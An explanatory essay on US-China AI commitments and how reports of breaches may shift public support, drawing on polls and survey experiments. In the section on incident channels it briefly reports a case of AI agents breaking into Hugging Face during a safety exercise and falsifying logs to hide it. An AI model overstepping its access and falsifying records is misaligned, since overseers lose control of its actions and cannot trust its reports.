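# Public support for international AI agreements and how news of breaches affects it

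## AI agreements, breaches and why public opinion matters

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments about how they will develop, use or oversee advanced artificial intelligence. Only a few exist, and most are recent and loosely worded. A breach is a full or partial failure to do what an agreement requires, such as reporting an accident three weeks late or not reporting it at all. When news of a breach arrives, officials such as ministers, negotiators and legislators' advisers have to judge whether the public will still back the agreement, and whether people will blame the country that broke it, the agreement itself or the leaders who signed it.

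Political scientists have worked on this question since the 1990s, first with theory and later with surveys, on subjects such as war threats, trade, climate and human rights. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on a broken AI agreement, so nearly all the relevant findings come from other fields. How well they apply to AI depends partly on what governments have promised each other about it.

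### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The main commitments between states at the end of 2026 come from two meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's statement promised the next round of the dialogue "by November 2026" and that of China's State Council "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. China's foreign minister added a broader aim, saying the leaders would jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new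 progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

The announcement did not specify the channel's format, the institutions that would run it or the procedures for responding to an incident, according to Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026). Officials were due to settle such details when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Hours before those talks, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* reported. The next day, back at the White House, he said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

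US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed at their talks in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how it would work. The Chinese account in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) is vaguer, saying that Xi called for more coordination so that AI stays "always under human control".

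### What binds, and what would count as a breach

A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, but China took no part in drafting it. Nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced looks like a treaty. Their announcements are political commitments, and a government that drops one embarrasses itself but probably breaks no law. The same holds for the promises that AI companies made in September's White House Accord and for Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains with 26 signatories, which The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* described as a non-binding declaration.

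In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that US-China talks should aim for neither a binding treaty nor shared norms. They offered as a possible model the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They wrote that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither side's restraint depended on the other's.

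The dialogue is the easiest commitment to check because its next round had a date. If November passed without a meeting, both governments missed it, whichever wording applies. A dialogue can also simply lapse, leaving the public with no obvious party to blame. American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

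Breaches of the incident channel agreement are harder to identify. Never setting up the channel would plainly be a breach, but staying silent about an incident would be one only if the two sides had agreed to report that kind of incident, and experts disagree about what kind that would be. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. VOA also described a case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Washington might well have to notify Beijing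 of a case like this under Triolo's interpretation, but perhaps not under Chan's. Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules that oblige their big AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, a government could stay silent because it did not know an incident had happened.

Bessent described the limits on military AI in two ways in one interview. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said humans should take part in "any military decisions", but he applied the ban on autonomy only to "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target on a small raid would break the first version but might not break the second. He also did not say what taking part means, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds has, in some sense, taken part. The guardrails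 have not been written yet, so they cannot be breached.

Because these commitments are so loose, the first public accusation will probably be of partial compliance, where a government takes real steps towards a commitment but does not fully meet it. The accused government will be able to argue that it did everything it promised. The two governments have also announced no verification, whether by inspection, records or technical means, that could settle the dispute.

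### Three different reactions

Suppose American newspapers report that AI agents from a Chinese laboratory got into the control systems of a US water utility, and that Beijing knew and never used the channel. An American reader might now want her country to leave the agreement. That would be a change in her support for the agreement, which covers wanting one's country to join, stay in and keep to it. Her approval of the government might also change, if she thinks worse of the president for having trusted Xi or better of him for speaking out. And she might want to punish China with sanctions or tighter limits on chip sales.

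These reactions don't always go together. A reader who wants sanctions may also decide that the hotline matters more than ever. Most experiments measure only one of the three, and it is easy to mistake that for a measure of another. For example, if a president's approval falls at home because he broke an agreement, that may be a good sign for the agreement, because presumably some people are angry that he didn't keep it.

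### Why a government might care

Research on war offers one reason that public opinion could hold an agreement together. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, James Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate further. Escalating in public increases the penalty a leader faces at home for backing down later, known as the audience cost. A leader who would face a high audience cost has reason not to bluff, so foreign governments have reason to believe him. Similarly, if voters penalise a leader who breaks a public promise to keep an agreement, the other side has more reason to trust that promise.

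In a simple model, a leader gains by breaking a commitment if *G* > *p* × *C*, where *G* is what the breach is worth to him, *C* is what he loses if voters hold it against him, and *p* is the chance that they find out and do so. If, for illustration, *G* is 3 and *C* is 10, he gains from a breach when *p* is one in five, because his expected loss is only 2, but not when *p* is one in two, because it rises to 5. So compliance information, which is what people learn about whether a party is keeping an agreement, matters as much as how strongly they feel about a breach.

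Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who fear them avoid the situations that would trigger them. Michael Tomz got around this problem by using surveys in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He described to Americans a scenario in which a foreign country invades its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion went ahead in both, but respondents disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat, and their disapproval grew the further he had escalated. Tomz tested military threats, and quietly failing to report an AI accident is a much less dramatic breach of a commitment.

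In AI agreements between the United States and China, ordinary voters put pressure mostly on the American side, because China has no competitive national elections. However, Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that regime insiders can punish leaders in many autocracies.

Opinion could also matter through conditional support, which lasts only as long as others keep to the agreement. A country that slows its own AI work while its rival speeds ahead has given up progress for nothing, and voters may see little point in continuing. Experiments in other fields have tested this kind of reciprocity. Conditional support fits poorly with the MacCarthy and Schonander approach. If neither side's restraint depended on the other's, cheating by Beijing would give Washington no reason to end its own restraint, but voters who hear that China cheated may disagree.

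Suttle's November 2023 draft, *The Relative Authority of International Law and Courts*, contrasts two explanations of why states obey international law. Rationalists stress the gains from cooperation and the value of a trustworthy reputation. Constructivists hold that people come to value the rules for their own sake, so leaders who break them face consequences at home. Suttle writes that the rationalist account fits trade and security best, while the constructivist one matters more for human rights law, where a state gains little from other states' good behaviour. An AI incident channel belongs with trade and security, since each side benefits when the other is candid. If that is right, findings on trade and arms should apply to it better than findings on human rights, though nobody has tested this.

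Sceptics doubt that public opinion matters much in practice. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argued that leaders avoid commitments clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Marc Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had been crucial in any of them. Few people follow treaties at all. Trump announced the joint guardrails in the middle of what KJZZ described as a rambling briefing that also covered Iran, the Federal Reserve and his hopes for a Nobel Peace Prize. Leaders also often go against public opinion when they notice it. At the same briefing, Trump promised to keep pushing for data centres, weeks after midterm voters in both parties had shown that they opposed unchecked building.

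The sceptics' point about attention is mostly a claim that *p* is small. AI may be a partial exception, since an incident that closes a hospital makes the news by itself, though a missed meeting does not.

### How an experiment measures a reaction

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. For example, 2,000 adults might all read that their country and a rival have agreed to report serious AI accidents to each other. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that the rival hid an accident last year. Everyone then says whether their country should stay in the agreement. Of the 1,000 who didn't read about the hidden accident, 600 (60%) say yes, compared with 520 (52%) of the 1,000 who did.

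Support was 8 percentage points lower among people who read the news, at 52 percent compared with 60 percent among those who did not. This is a relative fall of 13 percent, and press reports sometimes confuse the two figures. People were randomly assigned to read the news or not, so the groups should be alike on average in age, party and trust in the rival, and the news is the most likely reason for the gap.

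Surveying another 2,000 people would have given a slightly different number, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. For a difference between two percentages, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)/*n*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. Here the margin is about 4.3 points, so the interval runs from a fall of 3.7 points to a fall of 12.3. If researchers repeated the survey many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, which is what "statistically significant" means in most such studies. With only 400 people and the same percentages, the interval would run from a fall of nearly 18 points to a rise of nearly 2. That result would be compatible with no effect but also with a very large one, so it would not prove that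 the news made no difference.

In Suttle's study, British and American respondents read about a proposal to cut medical costs through compulsory licensing, in which a government lets other firms make a patented drug without the owner's consent. Some also read that the policy would violate international human rights law or trade law, and some that an international court had confirmed the violation. Reading that the policy was illegal lowered support in both countries and under both kinds of law. A court ruling lowered it further in every comparison, but the extra drop was statistically significant in only one or three of them, depending on the statistical model. These results were preliminary, and Suttle had not yet checked how representative the samples were. The study measured support for the offending policy, so it doesn't show whether respondents would have stayed in the treaty. It also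 didn't test whether saying a government broke a promise lowers support as much as saying it broke the law, and a critic of a broken US-China pledge on AI could not easily call the conduct illegal.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two proposed agreements whose features vary at random, such as who inspects the laboratories, how many countries join and what happens to a violator. If people choose proposals with international inspectors 55% of the time and proposals without them 45% of the time, inspectors raise a proposal's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points, averaged over the other features. Conjoint experiments are good for ranking the features of an agreement but poor at showing how many people want an agreement at all, because a respondent who dislikes both proposals still has to pick one.

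## Measuring support before any breach

To show that news of a breach lowered support for an agreement, a researcher needs to know how high support was beforehand. For AI there is no single starting figure. Since the summer of 2025, American pollsters have put support for acting with other countries on AI at 51%, 55% and 74%. Each figure is probably a fair measure of what that pollster asked, but the questions differed in whether they mentioned a cost, a rival, an enforcement agency or an alternative. No published poll appears to have asked about the AI commitments that Trump and Xi made in the autumn, so researchers would have to estimate initial support for those from questions on related subjects.

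### Support in principle

Support is highest when questions ask only whether something is a good idea, without raising any competing concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), produced with the university's schools of computing and business and published on 30 September, found that 91% of American adults think AI guardrails are very or somewhat important. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The institute, a nonprofit that argues for caution in AI development, designed and ran that survey itself on 10 and 11 June.

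Numbers like these are a poor measure of initial support for an agreement. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and some people agree with almost any statement in a poll. The wording can also assume part of the answer. The institute asked voters whether they agreed, in a single item, that powerful AI brings "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Eighty-four percent agreed, but a voter who doubted the risk and still wanted Congress to look into it had no way to say so.

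The institute found much lower support when its question involved other countries and gave both sides of the argument. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording. Voters read about a proposal for shared safety standards, similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation. They then read the supporters' argument that AI risks cross borders and the opponents' argument that such agreements could slow American progress while China continues without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed and 19% not sure. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats but still favoured the idea by 49% to 33%.

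A month earlier Fox News had commissioned a Democratic and a Republican polling firm to ask 1,002 registered voters a similar question. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. Because the Fox question left almost nobody undecided, the 51% is better compared with the 68% support among the institute's voters who took a side than with the 55% among all its voters. A likely reason for the gap is that "act independently" sounds respectable to many Americans, whereas the institute's alternative was simply to oppose cooperating. Wording may explain only part of the gap, because Fox's pollsters drew names at random from a voter file and mostly interviewed by phone, while the institute used volunteers from online panels.

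### Support at a stated cost

An AI agreement would have drawbacks for its members, perhaps a slower industry or a lost lead, so a useful survey question mentions them. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% supported the idea while 9% opposed it. When it offered four options on the pace of development, 30% of adults chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

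Most of these people would not see slower development as much of a drawback, though. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast would see a rule that slows it down as a benefit. The burden also falls first on AI companies, whose leaders few Americans trust. A Chinese lead would be harder to accept than slower development.

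Pollsters have asked about this tradeoff in several ways, and the answers differ widely. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that about eight in ten chose the careful approach. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters in June which goal they put first, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. The first question set competition with China against caution, and the second set it against freedom for developers. The institute's most popular option also combines two goals, and a voter who wants to keep the technology from Beijing may not care much whether America leads.

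Rating questions avoid the forced choice by letting people call several goals important. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. In that survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. In the Associated Press poll, slightly under half gave competing with China a high rating, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. Adults in the CBS News poll wanted slower development but also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both wishes would be easiest to meet if China slowed down too, which an agreement could bring about.

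### Support if a rival also signs

Pollsters rarely ask whether people would back limits if China accepted the same ones, which is the most important question about conditional support. The AI Policy Institute's item on shared standards comes close but leaves China out. The supporters' argument mentioned coordinating with allies, and the opponents' argument described China developing AI without restrictions. The 55% therefore measures support for something like an agreement among friendly countries. Support for an agreement that China had also signed might be higher, because the opponents' main argument would be weaker, or lower, because many Americans doubt that China would comply. To find out, a pollster would have to give random halves of a sample the same proposal, with China as a signatory in only one version.

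The closest poll to one on a treaty that binds rivals is about weapons. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, briefing them on each proposal and giving them arguments for and against it before asking their opinion. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74% favoured having the United States work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). The proposal respondents judged put a UN agency in charge of monitoring and enforcement, according to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

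Support for the weapons treaty had been 81% in March 2024. If the earlier sample was about the same size as the later one, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.3 points, so the 7-point drop is probably more than chance. The decline is still small for a period in which Washington was developing such weapons itself.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, who judged six military uses of AI that varied in how deadly they were and how much control humans kept. Publics were "conditionally permissive", meaning they did not reject military AI outright. This can be consistent with the Maryland result, because a person can want every country to give up a weapon and still want her own army to have it while other countries do. The researchers also found, against their expectation, that people who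 saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses. Perhaps some of them fear what an enemy would do with AI. If so, their support for a ban would depend heavily on whether it also bound the enemy.

The idea that people want both to compete and to cooperate goes back at least to a 2018 experiment reported in Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China, then rated their agreement with investing more in military AI and with working with China to avoid the dangers of a race. Agreement with one policy was almost unrelated to agreement with the other. Most of the messages changed little, but a warning about the risks of an arms race reduced support for more military investment. The technology and relations with Beijing have since changed so much that the figures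 are only of historical interest. The same is true of a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans, described in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. Half said the United States should use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to outpace China as fast as possible.

The 2024 question assumed an American lead, which many Americans no longer believe in. In Pew's June survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure. Someone who thinks America is ahead may see a joint freeze as a way to keep the lead, while someone who thinks China is ahead may see it as accepting defeat, or as the only way to stop the gap from growing. Pollsters can't tell these people apart unless they also ask which country is ahead.

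### Choosing between designs

The best evidence on what kind of AI rules people want comes from a conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026). In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The survey company Dynata recruited the respondents from its online panels and matched each sample to the national population by age, gender and education.

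Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. A short introduction to each topic described the benefits and dangers of AI in that area. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

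Safety had the largest effect. Proposals about safety were 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen, on average, than proposals about innovation. Government rules had a 2.9-point advantage over company rules, and international rules had the same advantage over national ones, so people chose international proposals roughly 51.5% of the time and national ones 48.5%. Differences that small are statistically significant only because the sample is so large. People were choosing between things they mostly liked, since even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

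The results differ widely between countries, which the averages don't show. The table gives the effect of each feature on a proposal's chance of being selected, in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
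|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

Of the seven countries surveyed, only China and the United States did not prefer international AI rules, and any serious AI treaty would need both. Chinese respondents leaned towards national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents across the seven countries favoured international rules most in warfare (by 5 points), but even there Chinese respondents strongly preferred national governance and Americans showed no significant preference. This is awkward for the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen talks.

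Both publics could still support a treaty. Adding up the estimates for each country suggests that a proposal with safety aims, government authority and international rules would win about 54% of its comparisons in China and 60% in the United States. The same proposal with national rules would win about 58% in China and 60% in the United States. Other features can make up for the four-point difference in China. A treaty would do best with Americans if its leaders presented it as a safety measure, and with Chinese respondents if governments kept firm control of it. Neither government can count on much support for a treaty simply because it is a treaty. That could matter after a breach, when politicians may offer national rules as a replacement.

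The American result probably combines opposing party preferences that cancel out. In the Fox News poll from May, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made little difference, but they measured it with questions about income equality, public ownership and the role of the state, and they combined all seven countries. Internationalism did matter in their study. People who agreed that their country should help solve global problems, even at some cost to its sovereignty, preferred international AI rules, and those who disagreed had almost no preference.

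The experiment is also a limited baseline for support for an agreement between rivals. The researchers described international regulation as "rules agreed internationally by many countries" and did not mention who would sign, what it would cost or how anyone would check compliance. Chinese or American respondents might feel quite differently about a two-country deal with their country's main competitor.

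### How firm the support is

A pollster can test how firm an opinion is by asking people for it, giving them the best arguments against it and asking again. Another method is to give the arguments to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves, which avoids the risk that people repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Pollsters have not published such a comparison for any of the 2025 and 2026 polls on international AI rules.

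The Maryland poll comes closest, because people there heard the opposing case before they decided. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the weapons treaty convincing, including the argument that a ban could give the upper hand to enemies that go on to use such weapons. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. Since at least 60% found an opposing argument convincing and 74% backed the treaty, at least 34% must have done both, because the two groups add up to 134% of the sample. These people took a worry about cheating or disadvantage seriously and still supported the treaty, so their support may be sturdier than that of people who have never heard the objection. But a report that an enemy had actually built the weapons would confirm their worry, and the poll can't show how they would react to that.

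Lundgren and Tallberg's data hint that respondents do not hold their preference for international rules firmly. The researchers showed the three topics in random order, and the preference was 2.8 points stronger on the topic people saw last than on the one they saw first. That difference is about as large as the average preference itself. The preference for safety over innovation did not change significantly with the order. About four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the results slightly stronger, if anything.

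Most Americans also haven't given the subject much thought as a political matter. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. This suggests that many would first form a view of an AI agreement when they heard that someone had broken it, though it doesn't mean their other answers about AI are insincere.

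### The same ban, with and without a majority

The AI Policy Institute's June survey shows how much a result can change when only the alternative changes. In one question, voters chose between two approaches to AI. The first would leave AI systems unregulated and hold only users responsible for illegal acts. The second would ban building systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. Voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%, with the rest unsure.

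In the next question the institute offered the same ban in almost identical words, but the alternative was mandatory guardrails, which would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks such as bioweapons and loss of human control. This time only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails. A newspaper could therefore accurately cite the same survey to report either that most voters want to ban more powerful AI or that only about one in five does.

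If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 in every 100 (63 minus 21) picked the ban in the first but not in the second. They need not have changed their minds, since anyone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no rules least would answer this way. The institute similarly interpreted the vote for the ban as mainly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. It found a similar but smaller shift in questions about local data centres. A ban on them won by 57% to 21% against centres with no special AI rules, but lost by 38% to 47% against centres with guardrails.

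Changing the alternative moved support for the ban by 42 points, about ten times the survey's margin of error. It could have the same effect on answers to a question about a broken agreement. Suppose people read that Beijing hid an AI accident and then say whether the United States should stay in the agreement. Some will compare the agreement with having no channel to Beijing and want to stay. Others will imagine a tougher deal with inspectors and say no, although they want more cooperation than the agreement provides. Unless the question names the alternative, the pollster will count the second group as people who have turned against AI agreements.

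## When one's own government breaks the agreement

For more than a decade, researchers have used survey experiments to test how opinion changes when people read that their government is breaking international law. None of these experiments was about AI. Chilton and Linos (2021) reviewed more than a dozen of them in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* and concluded that this information moves American opinion 4 to 20 percentage points towards compliance.

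The top of that range overstates the effect of a breach. It comes from a study in which Americans were about 20 points more supportive of a military intervention when the United Nations had approved it, with no violation involved. When Americans read about an actual violation, opinion usually shifted by 4 to 12 points, including about 6 for torture and 6 to 8 for drone strikes. The 4-point figure is from Chilton's study of solitary confinement, which used a demanding comparison. Some people read that the practice broke a treaty the United States had signed, and others read only that it violated human rights, so the difference reflects what the treaty added.

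Results outside the United States are less consistent. In one study, people in three countries read that their own government had broken international law while repressing an opposition group. Opinion moved 8 points towards compliance in India, did not change in Argentina and moved 4 points away from compliance in Israel. In Turkey, opinion moved 6 points away from compliance when people read about their country's legal duties to refugees. Chilton and Linos note that in the countries where opinion moved away from compliance, international law was already a bitter political issue and popular nationalist leaders had opposed it. An American president who attacks AI agreements as "globalist", as Trump did in November, might create similar conditions in the United States, and the older American findings would then be a poor guide.

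Most of these experiments were also about law, whereas Washington and Beijing's AI commitments are political. The difference may matter. Researchers in Japan asked about four practices that conflict with international law, including whaling and capital punishment. Some respondents read about Japan's legal obligations and others about what most countries do. *Public Preferences for International Law* reports that the legal message had the stronger effect. Chilton and Linos found that recommendations with no legal force can also move opinion, but that precise obligations move it more than vague ones. The AI commitments are neither legally binding nor precise, so the effect of breaking one may be towards the lower end of the American range.

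### Criticism and partial compliance

The Paris Agreement on climate change is a closer parallel, because each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and the agreement has no penalty for missing it. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested whether criticism from abroad could partly substitute for a penalty. In their first experiment, in autumn 2018, 2,884 American adults read about a future in which the United States joined the agreement and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25%. Some then read that the government passed no new laws, and others that it passed laws that would cut emissions by 5% or by the full 25%.

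Half the respondents read nothing about foreign reactions. The other half read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself" for doing nothing, or for doing so little. If it had fallen short of 25%, the countries also said it had violated its promises. All respondents then said whether they approved of what the government had done overall, and the table shows the share who did.

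| What the government did | Without criticism | With criticism | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% | −1 |
| 5% cut | 64% | 42% | −22 |
| 25% cut | 73% | 70% | −3 |

Criticism lowered approval only when the government had partly complied. Tingley and Tomz had expected this, because people who see both good and bad in what a government did are easier to persuade than people who have already made up their minds. Few respondents approved of doing nothing even before they heard from the critics, so criticism could not lower approval much further. A government that had fully complied could answer its critics by pointing out that it had kept its promise.

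In these figures, a government also gains more approval by keeping its word when other countries criticise breaches. Without criticism, going from a 5% cut to a 25% cut raises approval from 64% to 73%, a gain of 9 points for a much larger and more expensive policy. If other countries criticise the United States only when it falls short, the same step raises approval from 42% to 73%, a gain of about 30 points. If they criticise it whatever it does, approval rises from 42% to 70%, a gain of 28 points.

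But criticism also makes a first step less rewarding. Without criticism, a government that cuts emissions by 5% is 47 points more popular than one that does nothing, but criticism reduces that advantage to 26 points. Suppose, for illustration, that angering industry is as bad for a government as losing 30 approval points for a 5% cut and 70 for a 25% cut. Without criticism, the government makes the small cut and comes out 17 points ahead. With criticism, the small cut leaves it 4 points behind and the large one 13 points behind, so it does best by doing nothing. Similarly, a government willing to report only its worst AI incidents might stop reporting any if each report brought complaints about the ones it left out.

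All the respondents knew what the government had done, so the 22-point fall measures the effect of criticism, not of learning about the breach. In real life, people may assume at first that their government is complying. If they rate it as highly as the respondents who read about a 25% cut did, learning that it managed only 5% would lower its approval by 9 points, and foreign criticism would lower it by another 22. Learning that it did nothing would lower its approval by 56 points, and criticism would add little to that. Criticism therefore does much more damage to a government that has partly kept its promise than to one that has ignored it.

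Partial compliance is also the most likely kind of breach in AI agreements. If Americans reacted to AI as they did to emissions, a government that opened an incident channel but reported only some incidents would keep most of the credit as long as nobody complained. In the climate experiment, partial compliance kept 47 of the 56 points that separated doing nothing from full compliance. Such a government would also have the most to lose from criticism. But the emissions shortfall was obvious because 5% is less than 25%, and no comparable number exists for how many incidents a government ought to report, so critics would first have to persuade people that it had reported too few.

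The scenario was hypothetical, and Tingley and Tomz analysed only respondents who answered at least 80% of the comprehension questions correctly, though their conclusions were similar when they included everyone. Every respondent had just read a clear summary of the pledge and the outcome, which is more than most people know about any treaty. Tingley and Tomz describe their results as the potential effects of criticism, meaning how people would react if they heard about it.

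### How a government can answer its critics

A government can soften the effect of criticism by admitting fault. In October 2018, Tingley and Tomz gave 1,160 more people the version with foreign criticism and added a reply in which the US government said the other countries were right, apologised for not doing more and said it would work to reduce emissions in future. After a 5% cut in emissions, criticism followed by this apology lowered approval by 8 points, compared with 22 points when the government did not respond. The apology helped in all three party groups but worked best among Independents and Republicans.

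Another 1,214 people read a defiant reply, in which the government said other countries had no right to meddle and were trying to hurt or control the United States. The loss was still about 16 points. Defiance made criticism less damaging among Independents and Republicans but more damaging among Democrats, so a president who cares mainly about Republican voters might still choose it. Tingley and Tomz reused comparison figures from the first experiment instead of recruiting a new control group for each reply, so these estimates are a little less reliable than those in the table above.

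The apology promised better behaviour without requiring the government to give anything up. Tingley and Tomz doubt that the public would keep accepting it if emissions didn't fall. An apology may be harder to use for AI, because a government that apologises for hiding an incident must also admit the incident happened, perhaps while it is still investigating or while a company is facing lawsuits. Many governments would deny the accusation instead, and neither group read a denial.

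It made little difference who the critics were. In January 2021, 2,878 people read about the 5% cut with criticism from US allies, from countries that were not allies, from both, or from "many countries" as before. Criticism from "many countries" lowered approval by 19 points and the other versions by 13 to 16 points. Criticism from allies did not lower approval significantly more than criticism from others. We can infer little from this about a bilateral AI agreement, in which the critic would probably be Beijing, because a single named rival with an obvious motive differs from a large group of countries that aren't allies.

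Party mattered more. After a 5% cut, criticism from other countries lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. If other countries criticise only a shortfall, the approval gained by keeping the whole promise rises from 8 to 32 points among Democrats and from 7 to 22 among Republicans. The parties were much further apart on climate in 2018 than they are on AI in most recent polls, so their reactions to a broken AI agreement might differ less.

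### The promise or the policy

Respondents who disliked the 5% cut may have been angry about the broken promise, or may simply have wanted cleaner air and a safer climate. The difference matters for AI because in some breaches, such as a missed meeting, a government breaks a promise but changes hardly any policy that voters would notice.

*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2014) used a trade experiment to test whether people object to breaking an agreement or to the policy that breaks it. About 2,500 Americans read that a European company was selling metal brackets more cheaply than an American one and that the president had to decide whether to restrict imports. Everyone read that restrictions would protect American jobs. Some also read that, according to analysts who opposed restrictions, they would violate free trade agreements and lead to a lawsuit at the World Trade Organization. Approval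 of the president's restrictions was about 10 points lower in this group. Almost all of that difference came from people who had no opinion on trade policy. Supporters and opponents of free trade hardly reacted.

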